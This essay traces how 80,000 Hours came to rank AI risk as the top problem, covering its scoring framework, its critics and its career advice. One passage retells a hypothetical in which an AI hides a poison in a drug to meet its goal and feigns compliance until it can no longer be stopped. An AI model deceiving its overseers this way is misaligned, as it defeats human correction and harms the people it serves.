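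The staff gave several reasons for taking this seriously. They made the same point about intelligence as the gorilla comparison, and added that the evolutionary step from humans' ancestors to humans was probably small, so even a modest advantage over humans might matter a lot. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they know what loads it will carry, but a highly capable AI would work in situations nobody had anticipated. The staff saw a separate danger in governments using AI for war or social control. Dario Amodei, then one of their scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

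They also acknowledged their doubts. Narrower systems, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world before general AI existed. Advanced AI might not pursue goals at all. Progress past the human level might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from playing like strong club players to beating everyone. They concluded that the danger was plausible and the stakes large enough to justify preparing.

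One of their arguments is less convincing. Many prominent researchers had signed an open letter in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial", but GiveWell's staff weren't sure whether the signatories were worried about losing control of it. They saw reason for concern either way, because the signatories either shared the worry or had not engaged with the question. Since this argument reaches the same conclusion whatever the experts think, it is not evidence of how likely the danger is. The experts' lack of engagement is a reason for concern only in the sense that the risk is neglected and needs people to examine it.

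No staff member's account of the period gives this report as a reason for the organisation's change of mind. The two groups were certainly in touch. *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014) was Todd's interview with GiveWell's co-founder about which causes to work on. Funding for AI safety had a clearer effect on 80,000 Hours' advice. By the time of the report, Musk had given $10 million for research grants. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff had long worried about AI, each spent about $1 million a year. MacAskill had already cited funding of this kind in July 2015, when he argued that fewer people should earn to give.

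### Srinivasan's objection

In September 2015 the London Review of Books published *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She admired parts of the book and set up a regular donation to a charity halfway through reading it. But she thought that the effective altruism movement's calculations became less useful as the figures became less certain, and could then be used to tell people what they wanted to hear. She used AI as her example. By one journalist's account, existential risk had taken up much of a conference of effective altruists at Google's headquarters that summer.

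Srinivasan started from Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵² people might live in the future. If there is only a 1% chance that he is right, and someone can reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, or 10²¹ times a billion. (She wrote "a hundred billion times", which is far too low on these figures, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.) By this reasoning, it would be better to work on a remote risk with almost no chance of success than to help people who are alive now.

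80,000 Hours did not rank its causes this way, though the objection is a good one against anyone who does reason like that. If 80,000 Hours had, a low score for tractability could hardly have kept catastrophic risks in third place. AI did not dominate its advice to individuals either. When Srinivasan took the careers quiz on its website, the quiz recommended management consulting, and when she changed her answers to say she was bad at maths, it recommended politics.

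She also questioned motives, pointing out that Musk, Peter Thiel and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn all funded work on existential risk, and asking who would not like to believe that their own work was of "overwhelming humanitarian significance". Todd (2015) replied on the EA Forum a few days later, in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*. He called the essay some of the most thoughtful outside criticism he had seen in some time, but rejected this part of it. He wrote that the people around GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism had started with global poverty (and, at GiveWell, American education), and that hardly any had a background in computing. They had come to support AI safety research, he said, after years of arguing about it.

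The 2012 disputes and the 2014 list support him about the staff. It's harder to say the same of the donors, whom Srinivasan had in mind and who did work in technology. The staff were open to a different bias. They had heard the idea early because Bostrom worked nearby, and the colleagues who checked the 2014 list were in touch with his institute. People who hear an argument for years from clever neighbours may come to believe it because it is right, or because they rarely meet anyone who has thought as hard about the other side.

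Srinivasan also complained that the movement ignored the deeper causes of misery, such as war, nationalism and exploitation. Todd agreed that its members were likely to be biased towards the political status quo and had considered too narrow a range of causes. But he thought most of them would accept that these problems were important and still find them less tractable or less neglected than others. He thought people should decide whether to try to change a whole system by multiplying the value of the new system by the probability of bringing it about, then comparing the result with the next best option. He believed most effective altruists were unsure whether a new system would be much better, though he granted that bias might play some part in this. Srinivasan could fairly reply that the payoff from working on AI was also very uncertain.

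### OpenAI, AlphaGo and the 2016 call to action

Srinivasan had described the movement's favoured solution as spending more money on AI research. This description blurred the difference between making AI safer and making it more powerful. Musk blurred it too within three months, when he and other backers announced OpenAI, a billion-dollar project to develop AI for the good of humanity, in December 2015.

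80,000 Hours responded the following month with *Is now the time to do something about AI?* The staff expected OpenAI's plan to share its work freely to speed up progress and bring human-level AI closer. They also expected OpenAI to bring more money into safety research, which would worsen the shortage of qualified people. They could not tell whether the good effects would outweigh the bad, but thought action was more urgent either way, and invited readers who wanted to focus their careers on AI to get in touch.

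This article is almost certainly the "call to arms" that Todd described in interviews ten years later. He told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that it came out of the founding of OpenAI, the recent publication of *Superintelligence*, and the 4–1 victory of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Todd was impressed that AlphaGo relied on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and that the same approach might produce more breakthroughs. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his colleagues did not foresee how good language models would become.

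AlphaGo's match took place in March 2016, two months after the article, so it cannot have prompted the article. Todd dated *Superintelligence* to 2015, a year after it came out. His memory of the general mood is probably right, but of the three events, the staff cited only OpenAI in their writing at the time as a reason to act sooner. AlphaGo's win may have strengthened a view they already held.

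In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* opened with AlphaGo. The post announced a full problem profile on AI, an article making the case for and against working on the problem. The staff wrote that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities this century, and that funding for work on the risks was "well under $10 million a year".

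Todd did not change his own career. He thought he was better suited to building effective altruism, which would bring in people who could together do more than he could by working on AI himself. He also thought the movement could switch to another cause if AI turned out to be the wrong one. Much the same reasoning had put promoting effective altruism at the top of the list in 2014. He now says he almost wishes he had taken his own advice, because many of the people who followed it have risen to senior positions in AI safety research and government. In the last few years he has begun working directly on AI.

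## The scoring system that put AI first, 2016 and 2017

80,000 Hours introduced a new way of comparing problems with its AI profile of April 2016. Unlike the marks on the 2014 list, each mark now stood for a quantity, such as the money already going to a problem. A problem's marks added up to an estimate of how much good one more person could do by working on it. The staff ranked ten areas this way, and risks from AI got the highest total.

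80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the method. Open Philanthropy created the first version, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Both groups already took AI risk seriously, but the arithmetic itself does not favour AI, and the result depends on the estimates put into it.

### Good done per extra person

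Nobody can directly measure how much good one more person does by joining a problem, so 80,000 Hours splits the quantity into three ratios that people can estimate separately:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

From left to right, these are exact versions of scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability becomes the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness becomes the percentage that one extra person adds to the effort, which is 1% in a field of 100. The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person.

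Suppose that solving some problem would save a million years of healthy life every year, that 100 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 10% of it. One more person adds 1% to the effort. If a 100% increase solves 10% of the problem, a 1% increase solves roughly 0.1% of it, so the newcomer saves about 1,000 years of healthy life a year. (With the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours assumes, the answer is about 1.4 times higher, which is a trivial difference next to the uncertainty in the inputs.)

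In the 2016 version, staff scored solvability on a qualitative scale, so an extra point had no definite meaning. 80,000 Hours fixed this in February 2017 by adopting the definition based on doubling, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. In its announcement, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), the organisation acknowledged that solvability remained difficult to score.

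The revision also changed what counts as effort. Staff had tried to include work that helps with a problem by accident, such as biomedical research, which teaches scientists a lot about ageing although few of them set out to prevent it. This proved impractical, so from 2017 staff counted only money and people meant for the problem. They allowed for accidental help under solvability, because doubling a small deliberate effort achieves less where other people have already tried many of the promising approaches.

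In the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement, one reader objected that the new definition made poorly funded problems look intractable. The reader gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling a budget of $1 million a year would cover another 0.1% of the cost, while doubling a budget of $10 million would cover another 1%. The problem seems ten times more solvable with the larger budget. But it is also ten times less neglected, as a reply to the comment suggested, and the two changes cancel out. A low solvability score is therefore hard to interpret without the neglectedness score.

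### From ratios to points

80,000 Hours' staff scored problems logarithmically because the raw numbers vary so widely. By their figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming. Every two points mean a factor of ten, so one point is a factor of about 3.2. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer scores about one point more for scale. A problem's three scores can be added because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers.

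These are some of the rows that staff used to assign scores:

| Score | Scale: reduction in extinction risk | Scale: years of healthy life saved each year | Neglectedness: annual spending | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | |
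| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |

Scale also has columns for economic growth and for the incomes of the world's poorest 2 billion people. 80,000 Hours' examples range from saving three lives (0 points) to ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics (16). Sparing American teachers five minutes of red tape a day scores 6, curing cancer 12, and ending extreme poverty 14.

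When the columns for neglectedness disagree, the lowest score applies, since that is where most of the resources are. 80,000 Hours' example of this rule mistakenly gives 4 to a problem that attracts $10 billion a year, when its table gives 2. The staff also assumed that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search showed otherwise. This guards against obscure problems scoring too high because the staff hadn't heard of the people working on them.

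80,000 Hours supplied a key for interpreting the totals. At 28 points, one extra person saves a million years of healthy life each year or lowers existential risk by 0.001%. At 24 the figures are 10,000 years or 0.00001%, and at 20 they are 100 years (about two lives) or 0.0000001%.

### How AI scored 27

Rob Wiblin (2017) gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability in his revised profile for 80,000 Hours, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*.

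- Scale: he estimated a 1% to 10% risk that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years. Removing a 1% risk scores 14 and removing a 10% risk scores 16, so 15 is the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, that midpoint is about 3%.
- Neglectedness: about $10 million a year went into the problem, and fewer than 100 people in the world worked on it directly. Both figures score 8.
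- Solvability: he thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which scores 4.

The total is 15 + 8 + 4 = 27. A score of 28 means that one extra person lowers existential risk by 0.001%. One point fewer divides this by about 3.2, so a score of 27 means a reduction of roughly 0.0003%.

Multiplying the inputs directly gives the same answer as adding the scores. If the whole risk is about 3% and doubling the effort removes 1% of that risk, the reduction is 0.03 percentage points. Doubling the field would take 100 people, so the reduction is 0.0003 percentage points per person. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because the two methods are the same calculation.

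A reduction of 0.0003% is three chances in a million. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, lowering its probability by that much would save over 20,000 lives in expectation, about twice the number in the banker campaign's headlines. It isn't clear whether this would take a year or a whole career, because the key gives healthy life saved per year but no period for the reduction in existential risk.

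The profile's estimate also covers a wider range of disasters than the scale score does. Wiblin put the risk of a "serious catastrophe" at 1% to 10%, and some serious catastrophes would be much less bad than extinction. The scale score measures reductions in the risk of extinction, or equally large gains in the expected value of the future. If only a third of the risk came from catastrophes as bad as extinction, the scale score would fall by a point to 14, and the total to 26.

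### The other nine areas

A summary of the 2016 ranking, EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, puts AI at the top and health in poor countries at the bottom, with AI over 1,000 times more promising. Only AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research were labelled "recommended", while the other seven areas were "sometimes recommended". AI had overtaken the other two recommended areas, which had jointly led the 2014 list. 80,000 Hours soon added biosecurity, counting it among the top areas when reviewing its work in 2016.

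On this comparison, AI's six-point lead over health in poor countries, a thousandfold gap, comes mostly from neglectedness. Global health spending of $300 billion a year exceeds the largest amount in the table, so it scores 0, against 8 for AI. Scale made much less difference, since AI scored 15 and ending extreme poverty, a larger goal than improving health, would score 14. Health in poor countries probably gained a few points on solvability, because mosquito nets and vaccines are known to work and need only more money and better delivery.

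AI ranked above factory farming because of its scale. A reader, OmariZi, later asked on the EA Forum why AI ranked so much higher when the short descriptions of the two problems looked alike. 80,000 Hours replied that it rated them similarly for neglectedness and solvability but thought the scale of AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger. It estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%, and at the time it put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. The comparison measures both problems by their effects on the long-run future, so a person who cares most about the animals suffering now would have no reason to accept it.

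Not everyone who worried about AI put it first. In *Best problems to work on?*, one blogger admired the score table and plotted it in three dimensions, but ranked the problems differently. Among threats to humanity's survival, the blogger put nuclear war first, because it could happen at any time, and engineered pandemics second. AI was third for humanity as a whole, though the blogger thought it might deserve first place for research groups that could do something about its neglect. The blogger also proposed working on ageing, which kills 100,000 people a day. 80,000 Hours had used ageing as its example of a huge, neglected problem that many scientists believe is very hard to solve.

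### How far the scale score depends on the future

80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist perspective, so in practice it judges a problem's scale by its significance for future generations. Its *Yardsticks* (2014), published two years before the scoring system, explained why. Nobody can count the people a policy will affect over thousands of years, so the staff wanted a substitute that tracks long-run welfare and is easy to measure. Economists often use growth. The staff gave growth some weight but thought that, because it must eventually stop, faster growth today mainly makes it stop sooner. They thought reducing existential risk was more important, as Bostrom had argued.

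At the time, however, they wrote that existential risk was hard to measure and that they needed simpler indicators of it. They were highly unsure which to choose, but their best suggestions included how well humanity cooperates and how wisely it uses its powers. The scoring system returned to existential risk itself, with a percentage in every row of the scale table. This made problems much easier to compare, but someone still had to estimate the percentages, and existential risk had not become easier to measure since 2014.

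AI's score depends heavily on the choice of column. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and only people alive now are counted, the same 3% risk over a century means about 225 million expected deaths, or 2.25 million a year. At 40 years of healthy life lost per death, that is 90 million years of healthy life a year, which scores about 12 instead of 15. AI's total would fall to 24, and its lead over health in poor countries would shrink from a little over six points to about three. 80,000 Hours considers a difference of three points or fewer a close call.

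So AI would still have scored well without any weight on future generations, mostly because of its neglectedness. But its clear lead over health in poor countries depended on a moral view that many people reject. 80,000 Hours called the exchange rates between the columns extremely uncertain, said that people with different values could use their own definition of scale, and offered readers a quiz that reordered the list based on their answers.

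### Narrow problems and broad ones

A problem's score also depended on how the staff defined it. 80,000 Hours warned that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and health in Kenya will look more pressing than health in Costa Rica. Both results are correct, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and 80,000 Hours noted that someone with a motive could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it.

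The AI area was much narrower than health in poor countries. The $10 million covered only work aimed at making advanced AI safe, and excluded the far larger sums that companies spent on making AI reliable for their customers. The $300 billion for health included spending on everything from hospital wages to heart surgery, most of which effective altruists would not recommend.

The best health charities are a fairer comparison. In the neglectedness table, one worker is equivalent to $100,000 of annual spending. At GiveWell's figure of $100 for a year of healthy life, that would buy 1,000 years, which scores 22. AI would then lead by five points, a factor of about 300. For someone who counts only people alive now, it would lead by two points, a factor of ten. The best part of AI safety might also score above 27, but in 2017 that part was much harder to identify than the best health charities.

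### Solvability as a guess

80,000 Hours says that solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score, because it depends on the future, while spending and staff numbers exist now. For malaria or tuberculosis, past programmes show roughly what more money would achieve. For problems that need new ideas, 80,000 Hours staff had to judge solvability themselves, ideally after surveying experts. They scored by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

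80,000 Hours judged that doubling the effort on AI risk would cut the risk by around 1%, though its profile says nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow. AI's total would be 25 if the cut were 0.1%, and 29 if it were 10%. The cut would have to be around 0.001% to erase AI's 1,000-fold lead over health in poor countries, so a moderate error in this score would not have changed which of the two came out ahead.

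The 1% figure also fits oddly with the profile's optimism. Wiblin wrote that humanity could probably solve the technical problem if it made the effort. But if every doubling of the workforce removes about 1% of the risk, going from 100 workers to a million takes only 13 doublings and removes about an eighth of it. For Wiblin's view to hold, either the 1% was a cautious estimate or returns would have to improve at some point, perhaps after a breakthrough. According to the profile, though, the easiest discoveries will come early, which is the usual argument for diminishing returns and makes a later improvement less likely.

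In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff, a Harvard student, argued that a 1% reduction was so negligible that the movement should ask whether such work was effective at all. This misunderstands the method, since 1% of a very large problem, divided among only 100 people, can be a great deal per person. Sadoff had a stronger case in complaining that 80,000 Hours neither cited a source for the 1% to 10% risk nor explained it. The staff estimated scale and solvability themselves, so neglectedness was the only AI score based on things people could count.

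### How much weight the staff put on the totals

The staff called the conversion of scores into lives and risk extremely approximate and preferred to use the scores for comparing problems. Even then, they advised readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt", because each score is imprecise and adding them increases the uncertainty. They had reasonable confidence in a comparison only when the totals differed by four points or more.

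Some of the gaps between areas were 10,000-fold, which 80,000 Hours again thought too large. A very high score might just reflect a mistake the staff hadn't noticed. The future is also so unpredictable that work on an unpromising problem may turn out to be very useful, which limits how far ahead any problem can be. The scores also left out personal fit. Readers could add up to four points for it, a factor of 100, which would reverse many of the gaps in the table.

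The case for using numbers despite all this was that they reveal large differences that intuition misses and open the assumptions to criticism. The AI score did make its assumptions easier to challenge, since anyone who thinks the risk is 0.01% instead of 3% can subtract five points and see how the ranking changes.

### The profile's case for working on AI

Most of the 2017 profile is a qualitative argument. Wiblin wrote that 80,000 Hours' staff were sceptical when they first encountered these ideas in 2009 and grew more concerned as they read more. He compared the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

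His main evidence that this might happen soon was AlphaGo. In October 2015 the program beat a professional Go player for the first time, which few people had expected. Within about a year of its match against Lee Sedol, it had won 60 games in a row against the world's best players, and no human could match it. Some experts had thought that Go would take at least another decade. Wiblin acknowledged that Go is only a game and that predictions about technology are often badly wrong.

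To explain the danger, Wiblin described a drug company that gives its algorithms more and more freedom to design and test compounds, because the humans' ideas are usually worse. The company sets them the goal of reducing cancer. They design a drug that prevents cancer, so that people will want it, but they also include a hidden component. People everywhere start taking the drug. Years later the component turns into a poison and kills everyone who has taken it, which meets the goal because the dead can't get cancer. Wiblin argued that staff could not count on switching such a system off, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would appear to do what they wanted until it was certain that they couldn't stop it.

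The story illustrates how a goal can go wrong, but it is not evidence that one will. It also depends on a machine that does exactly what people programmed it to do, like the heat-seeking missile Wiblin compared it to. That fits poorly with the profile's description of deep learning, in which programs teach themselves from data and rewards. People who train a system this way may never state its goal precisely and may not know what goal it has learned. The danger Wiblin described therefore remains, but its most likely cause is a flaw in training rather than a badly worded instruction.

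Wiblin then argued that the problem was neglected. Global spending on AI safety would be about $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015. The world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. At the 2015 level of safety spending, AI would have scored 9 for neglectedness instead of 8. He also thought that a single paper on how governments should handle AI could be a large contribution, since so few existed.

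80,000 Hours rated the depth of its research as medium, which meant that staff had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise and investigated at least one key uncertainty in depth. The experts it named included Bostrom; Jaan Tallinn, who funded work in the field; Jan Leike, a DeepMind researcher; and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They knew the subject well, but nearly all of them had already decided that it was worth their time or money. Such a group can describe who is working on what, but is less reliable on whether the risk is 3% or 0.03%.

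When 80,000 Hours announced the first profile in 2016, it described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics. By 2017, Wiblin listed five kinds of work: technical research, strategy and policy, supporting roles such as management and communications, advocacy, and earning to give. Like MacAskill in 2015, he thought researchers were scarcer than money. He also warned that policy work could easily do harm. For example, telling governments that AI would give them a strategic advantage might help start an arms race. His list of ten organisations that were good places to work included Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

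### The objections it listed

Wiblin listed several arguments against treating the problem as pressing. Some experts thought that machines more capable than people were a long way off, and he pointed readers to articles on both sides in *MIT Technology Review*. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to surpass people at every task, but so gradually, and with control spread among so many people, that nobody could cause a global disaster. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people could build AI as a passive tool that answers questions instead of an agent that acts, but he had since changed his mind and become one of the field's main funders. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead.

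His general reply was that people buy fire insurance without being certain that their house will burn down. This answers people who want proof before acting, but it doesn't justify putting AI first. How much insurance is worth buying depends on its price and the chance of a fire. Sadoff pointed out that money spent on a hypothetical catastrophe can't go to people dying of tuberculosis. To rank the two problems, 80,000 Hours had to rely on its estimate of the risk.

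Hanson's objection is the most serious of these for the score. If change is gradual and spread among many companies and countries, people will have time to notice faults and correct them. Both scale and solvability might fall, because the faults would be smaller and the people who run the systems would have their own reasons to fix them, so a volunteer for AI safety would add less. Wiblin didn't answer this objection separately. He wrote only that the staff had looked into the arguments and mostly agreed with the people who were more worried.

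Wiblin responded in more detail to the objection that it was too early to start. If human-level AI were centuries away, people might build it with methods so different that today's research would be useless. He answered that surveys gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, which was reason enough to begin. He added that the solution might need a series of insights, each building on the last, that nobody could rush at the last minute, and that early work would at least create a community ready to act later. Today's leading systems still use deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, so the fear about methods has not come true so far.

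### The forecasts in 2026

The profile's main forecast came from a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, 29 of whom replied. More than half of those who replied saw a better than even chance that by 2050 a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. More than half also saw a greater than 10% chance of this by 2024. With so few replies, the results may mostly reflect the views of researchers who found the question interesting.

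The earlier date passed without such a machine, as the respondents had thought likely, so this is hardly evidence against them. The later date is still 24 years away, and 80,000 Hours now thinks that date may have been too cautious. Its current guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, says that AI has progressed even faster than the staff anticipated in 2016, and its list of problems says AGI could arrive within the next decade.

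## How the ranking became career advice, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, 80,000 Hours turned its ranking of problems into career advice. It first set out the moral view behind the ranking, then recommended specific courses, employers and vacancies.

### Future generations first

In September 2017, Wiblin interviewed Toby Ord about putting the long-run future first. 80,000 Hours introduced the episode by calling the welfare of future generations "our number one moral concern" and saying that this follows from almost any ethical outlook, including common sense. Todd made the case for the same priority in October, in 80,000 Hours' *Why our impact in millions of years could be what most matters*. He argued that the concern most people already have for future generations has surprising implications.

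That goes too far, because someone can accept Parfit's point about the broken glass and still think they owe more to people alive now. 80,000 Hours later took a more moderate position when it rewrote Todd's article as *Longtermism*. It now denies that concern for the future makes the present generation unimportant, and acknowledges that longtermism alone does not settle how best to help.

80,000 Hours published *The case for reducing existential risks* in the same month as Todd's article. The *November 2017 EA Newsletter* covered Todd's article and, right after it, people who were trying to reduce the risks from advanced AI.

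### Ten priority paths

In 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article on the world's highest-impact career paths, which it expected to be among its most important that year. The article told readers to draw up a shortlist by picking the two to four global problems they think most pressing, identifying the main bottlenecks to progress on each, and looking for careers that would relieve them. Readers then keep the options that suit them best and estimate the impact of each in numbers. If nothing suitable is left, they start again. Todd explained the advice in much the same order on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

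The article also listed ten "priority paths", careers in which the staff thought the right person could do an especially large amount of good:

1. AI policy and strategy
2. AI safety technical research
3. Grantmaking in the top problem areas
4. Work in effective altruist organisations
5. Operations management in organisations that focus on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism
6. Global priorities research
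7. Research and strategy on biological risks
8. Expertise on China
9. Earning to give in quantitative trading
10. Research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

The method let readers choose their own problems, but the staff based the list of priority paths on their own choices. AI took the first two places, and no path was specific to global health or factory farming, though the problem ranking covered both. A reader who picked global health at the first step was left with five broad categories: research, government, effective nonprofits, using an unusual strength where someone needed it and, failing those, earning to give. 80,000 Hours called the priority paths "extremely competitive" but thought the five categories would offer almost every graduate at least one good option.

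The staff also came to put more emphasis on entering a priority path directly and less on first building career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs. In the notes to its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours listed among its mistakes that it still hadn't updated its articles on career capital, so people who relied on the website were reading the older advice.

### What it told future AI safety researchers

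Advice on the technical path began as a reading list. In *AI safety syllabus*, Leike (2016) told undergraduates to study mathematics and computer science, to choose theoretical courses over applied ones, and to finish their master's degree with at least one paper at an international conference, even if that took longer. They were then to do a PhD in machine learning or a related field, which Leike called "usually a prerequisite" for a research job, and turn to safety only in the last year or two. The first openings were internships and doctoral places with 19 research groups, and a year-long residency at Google that was harder to get into than a top graduate school.

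In June 2017, 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* called AI "our highest-scoring problem area" and concluded that working on it would be the best option for people with a machine learning PhD, unless they disagreed with the ranking or had significant experience in another high-priority area. Admission depended almost entirely on evidence that the applicant could do research, ideally one or two publications, and much less on grades. The review warned about four to six years of low pay, the strain on students' mental health, and a field so fashionable that 700 people had signed up for MIT's introductory course. A typical machine learning engineer earned $150,000 a year, but the review suggested earning to give only as a temporary or backup option.

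In 2018, 80,000 Hours publicised a shorter route into the field when it interviewed Daniel Ziegler on its podcast. Ziegler had dropped out of a Stanford PhD that might have taken six years, spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. He thought many others could do the same, but 80,000 Hours had invited him because he succeeded, so his case is weak evidence of their chances. The same year, the organisation raised its bar for recommending technical research, and fewer people moved into it as a result.

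In November 2021, 80,000 Hours set out the revised path in *AI safety researcher career review*. A PhD from a good school was still the usual first step for researchers, because academic centres and DeepMind were likely to require one. Engineers, who build the systems and do the analysis that research needs, could take a master's degree or train in industry. People could also come from neuroscience, and there were some openings for social scientists. 80,000 Hours told readers to ask whether they had a reasonable chance of a post at one of the top research centres, where it expected most of the important work to happen. Funding was plentiful, and the field mainly needed people who could use it.

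A reader commented that the advice about the PhD might be out of date, citing a podcast interview with Leike, who had written the original syllabus. The reader also wanted a note on what students give up by starting a long degree if advanced AI may arrive soon. *AI safety technical research career review*, a later rewrite, said that strong software engineers could apply for some research roles immediately, even without a background in machine learning. For them, this replaced a route that began with about ten years of university.

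### What it told future AI policy experts

Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute whom Wiblin had consulted for the AI profile, wrote the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He distinguished short-term issues, such as driverless cars and biased algorithms, from long-term ones, such as how to prevent an arms race over powerful AI. He estimated that less than a tenth of the work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and expected contributions there to be much more valuable.

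He advised students to become familiar with many disciplines and expert in at least one, such as law, economics, political science or security studies. An undergraduate might combine computer science with politics or economics. He recommended that everyone read about three AI papers a week until they could talk competently with researchers at a conference. For early experience, he suggested internships in the White House, Congress or a federal agency, fellowships that bring people with recent PhDs into American government, and in Britain the Civil Service Fast Stream or a job with a member of parliament. He was particularly keen on AI researchers moving into policy, because few people there had a strong technical background. As a rough test of fit, he suggested that anyone who found the whole reading list boring should probably do something else.

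Brundage thought research should come first, because there were few good proposals to campaign for and he expected that carrying out long-term policy would not become especially critical for years. Carrick Flynn, who had commented on drafts of the guide, was more discouraging in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn wrote that until researchers had answered some basic questions, a large majority of the people interested in the field, even extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly. Flynn advised them to build up their abilities and get into influential positions in the meantime. If Flynn was right, most readers could prepare for the career at the top of the 2018 list but could not yet do it.

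The advice then shifted towards government, which had far more jobs. 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argued that hundreds of people could usefully build expertise in roles that might one day let them influence AI policy. The staff had spoken to three senior US officials, three congressional staffers and several others. They recommended the path to thoughtful Americans, particularly those who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. Some of the best posts would be closed to foreigners. They called the path high-risk because a person might spend a career in government and have little effect, but they thought the work would be remarkably important in some scenarios.

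*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review from around the end of 2021, kept this division between research and policy posts. According to the review, newcomers to research had until recently needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field fairly quickly. Some organisations had since begun to hire assistants and analysts, but mentors and posts were still scarce, and researchers needed to be good enough for a top-ten graduate school. The policy posts "could absorb hundreds of people". They suited patient people who were good at maintaining relationships, preferably US citizens with nothing in their past that might cause trouble in a politically sensitive job. The review advised newcomers to policy to spend their first few years learning how government worked, without pushing for any specific proposal, because it was easy to make things worse by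 accident.

### How the advice reached people

By 2018, 80,000 Hours was openly trying to fill particular jobs, and described its aim as solving "the most pressing skill bottlenecks" in the most pressing problems. Its articles and podcast introduced people to the priority paths, and its advisers helped the most promising people enter them. Readers typically took several years to change their plans, and almost all of the most valuable changes involved some personal contact with the staff or the wider movement.

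The career guide, which dated from 2016, was the broadest introduction. In 2018 the staff decided that it appealed more to undergraduates than to people in their late twenties and focused too little on the top problem areas, and they planned to replace it with a series called "key ideas". They also removed most links to the careers quiz, which had steered Srinivasan towards management consulting, although it had been one of their largest sources of newsletter subscribers. The guide eventually returned in a new version, which Todd wrote with help from the analyst Benjamin Hilton, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. 80,000 Hours also gave away books that supported the same priorities as its articles. Its longtermism page offers new newsletter subscribers *The Precipice*, Ord's book about the future of humanity and the threats to it.

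The podcast covered AI policy from its first episode. In June 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) discussed who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to use, and promoted Brundage's guide. The podcast released 34 episodes in 2018, totalling 66 hours, and its subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000. Not all of them came for AI, since three of the four most downloaded episodes were interviews with the economists Tyler Cowen, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson. The fourth was with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. One listener, who had already read a lot about AI safety, wrote that this interview made the ideas "click".

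One-to-one advising was the most selective channel. Staff sorted applicants by their chances of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact, and how much an adviser could help them, and called roughly the top fifth "tier 1". A typical tier 1 applicant had a quantitative degree from a top-20 university, had become interested in AI safety through the website, and wanted contacts in the field. Demand was so high in 2018 that 80,000 Hours closed applications for most of the year and collected over 3,800 names on a waiting list. It invited 2,098 of these people to apply, 23% did, and it placed 16% of those applicants, fewer than 80 people, in tier 1.

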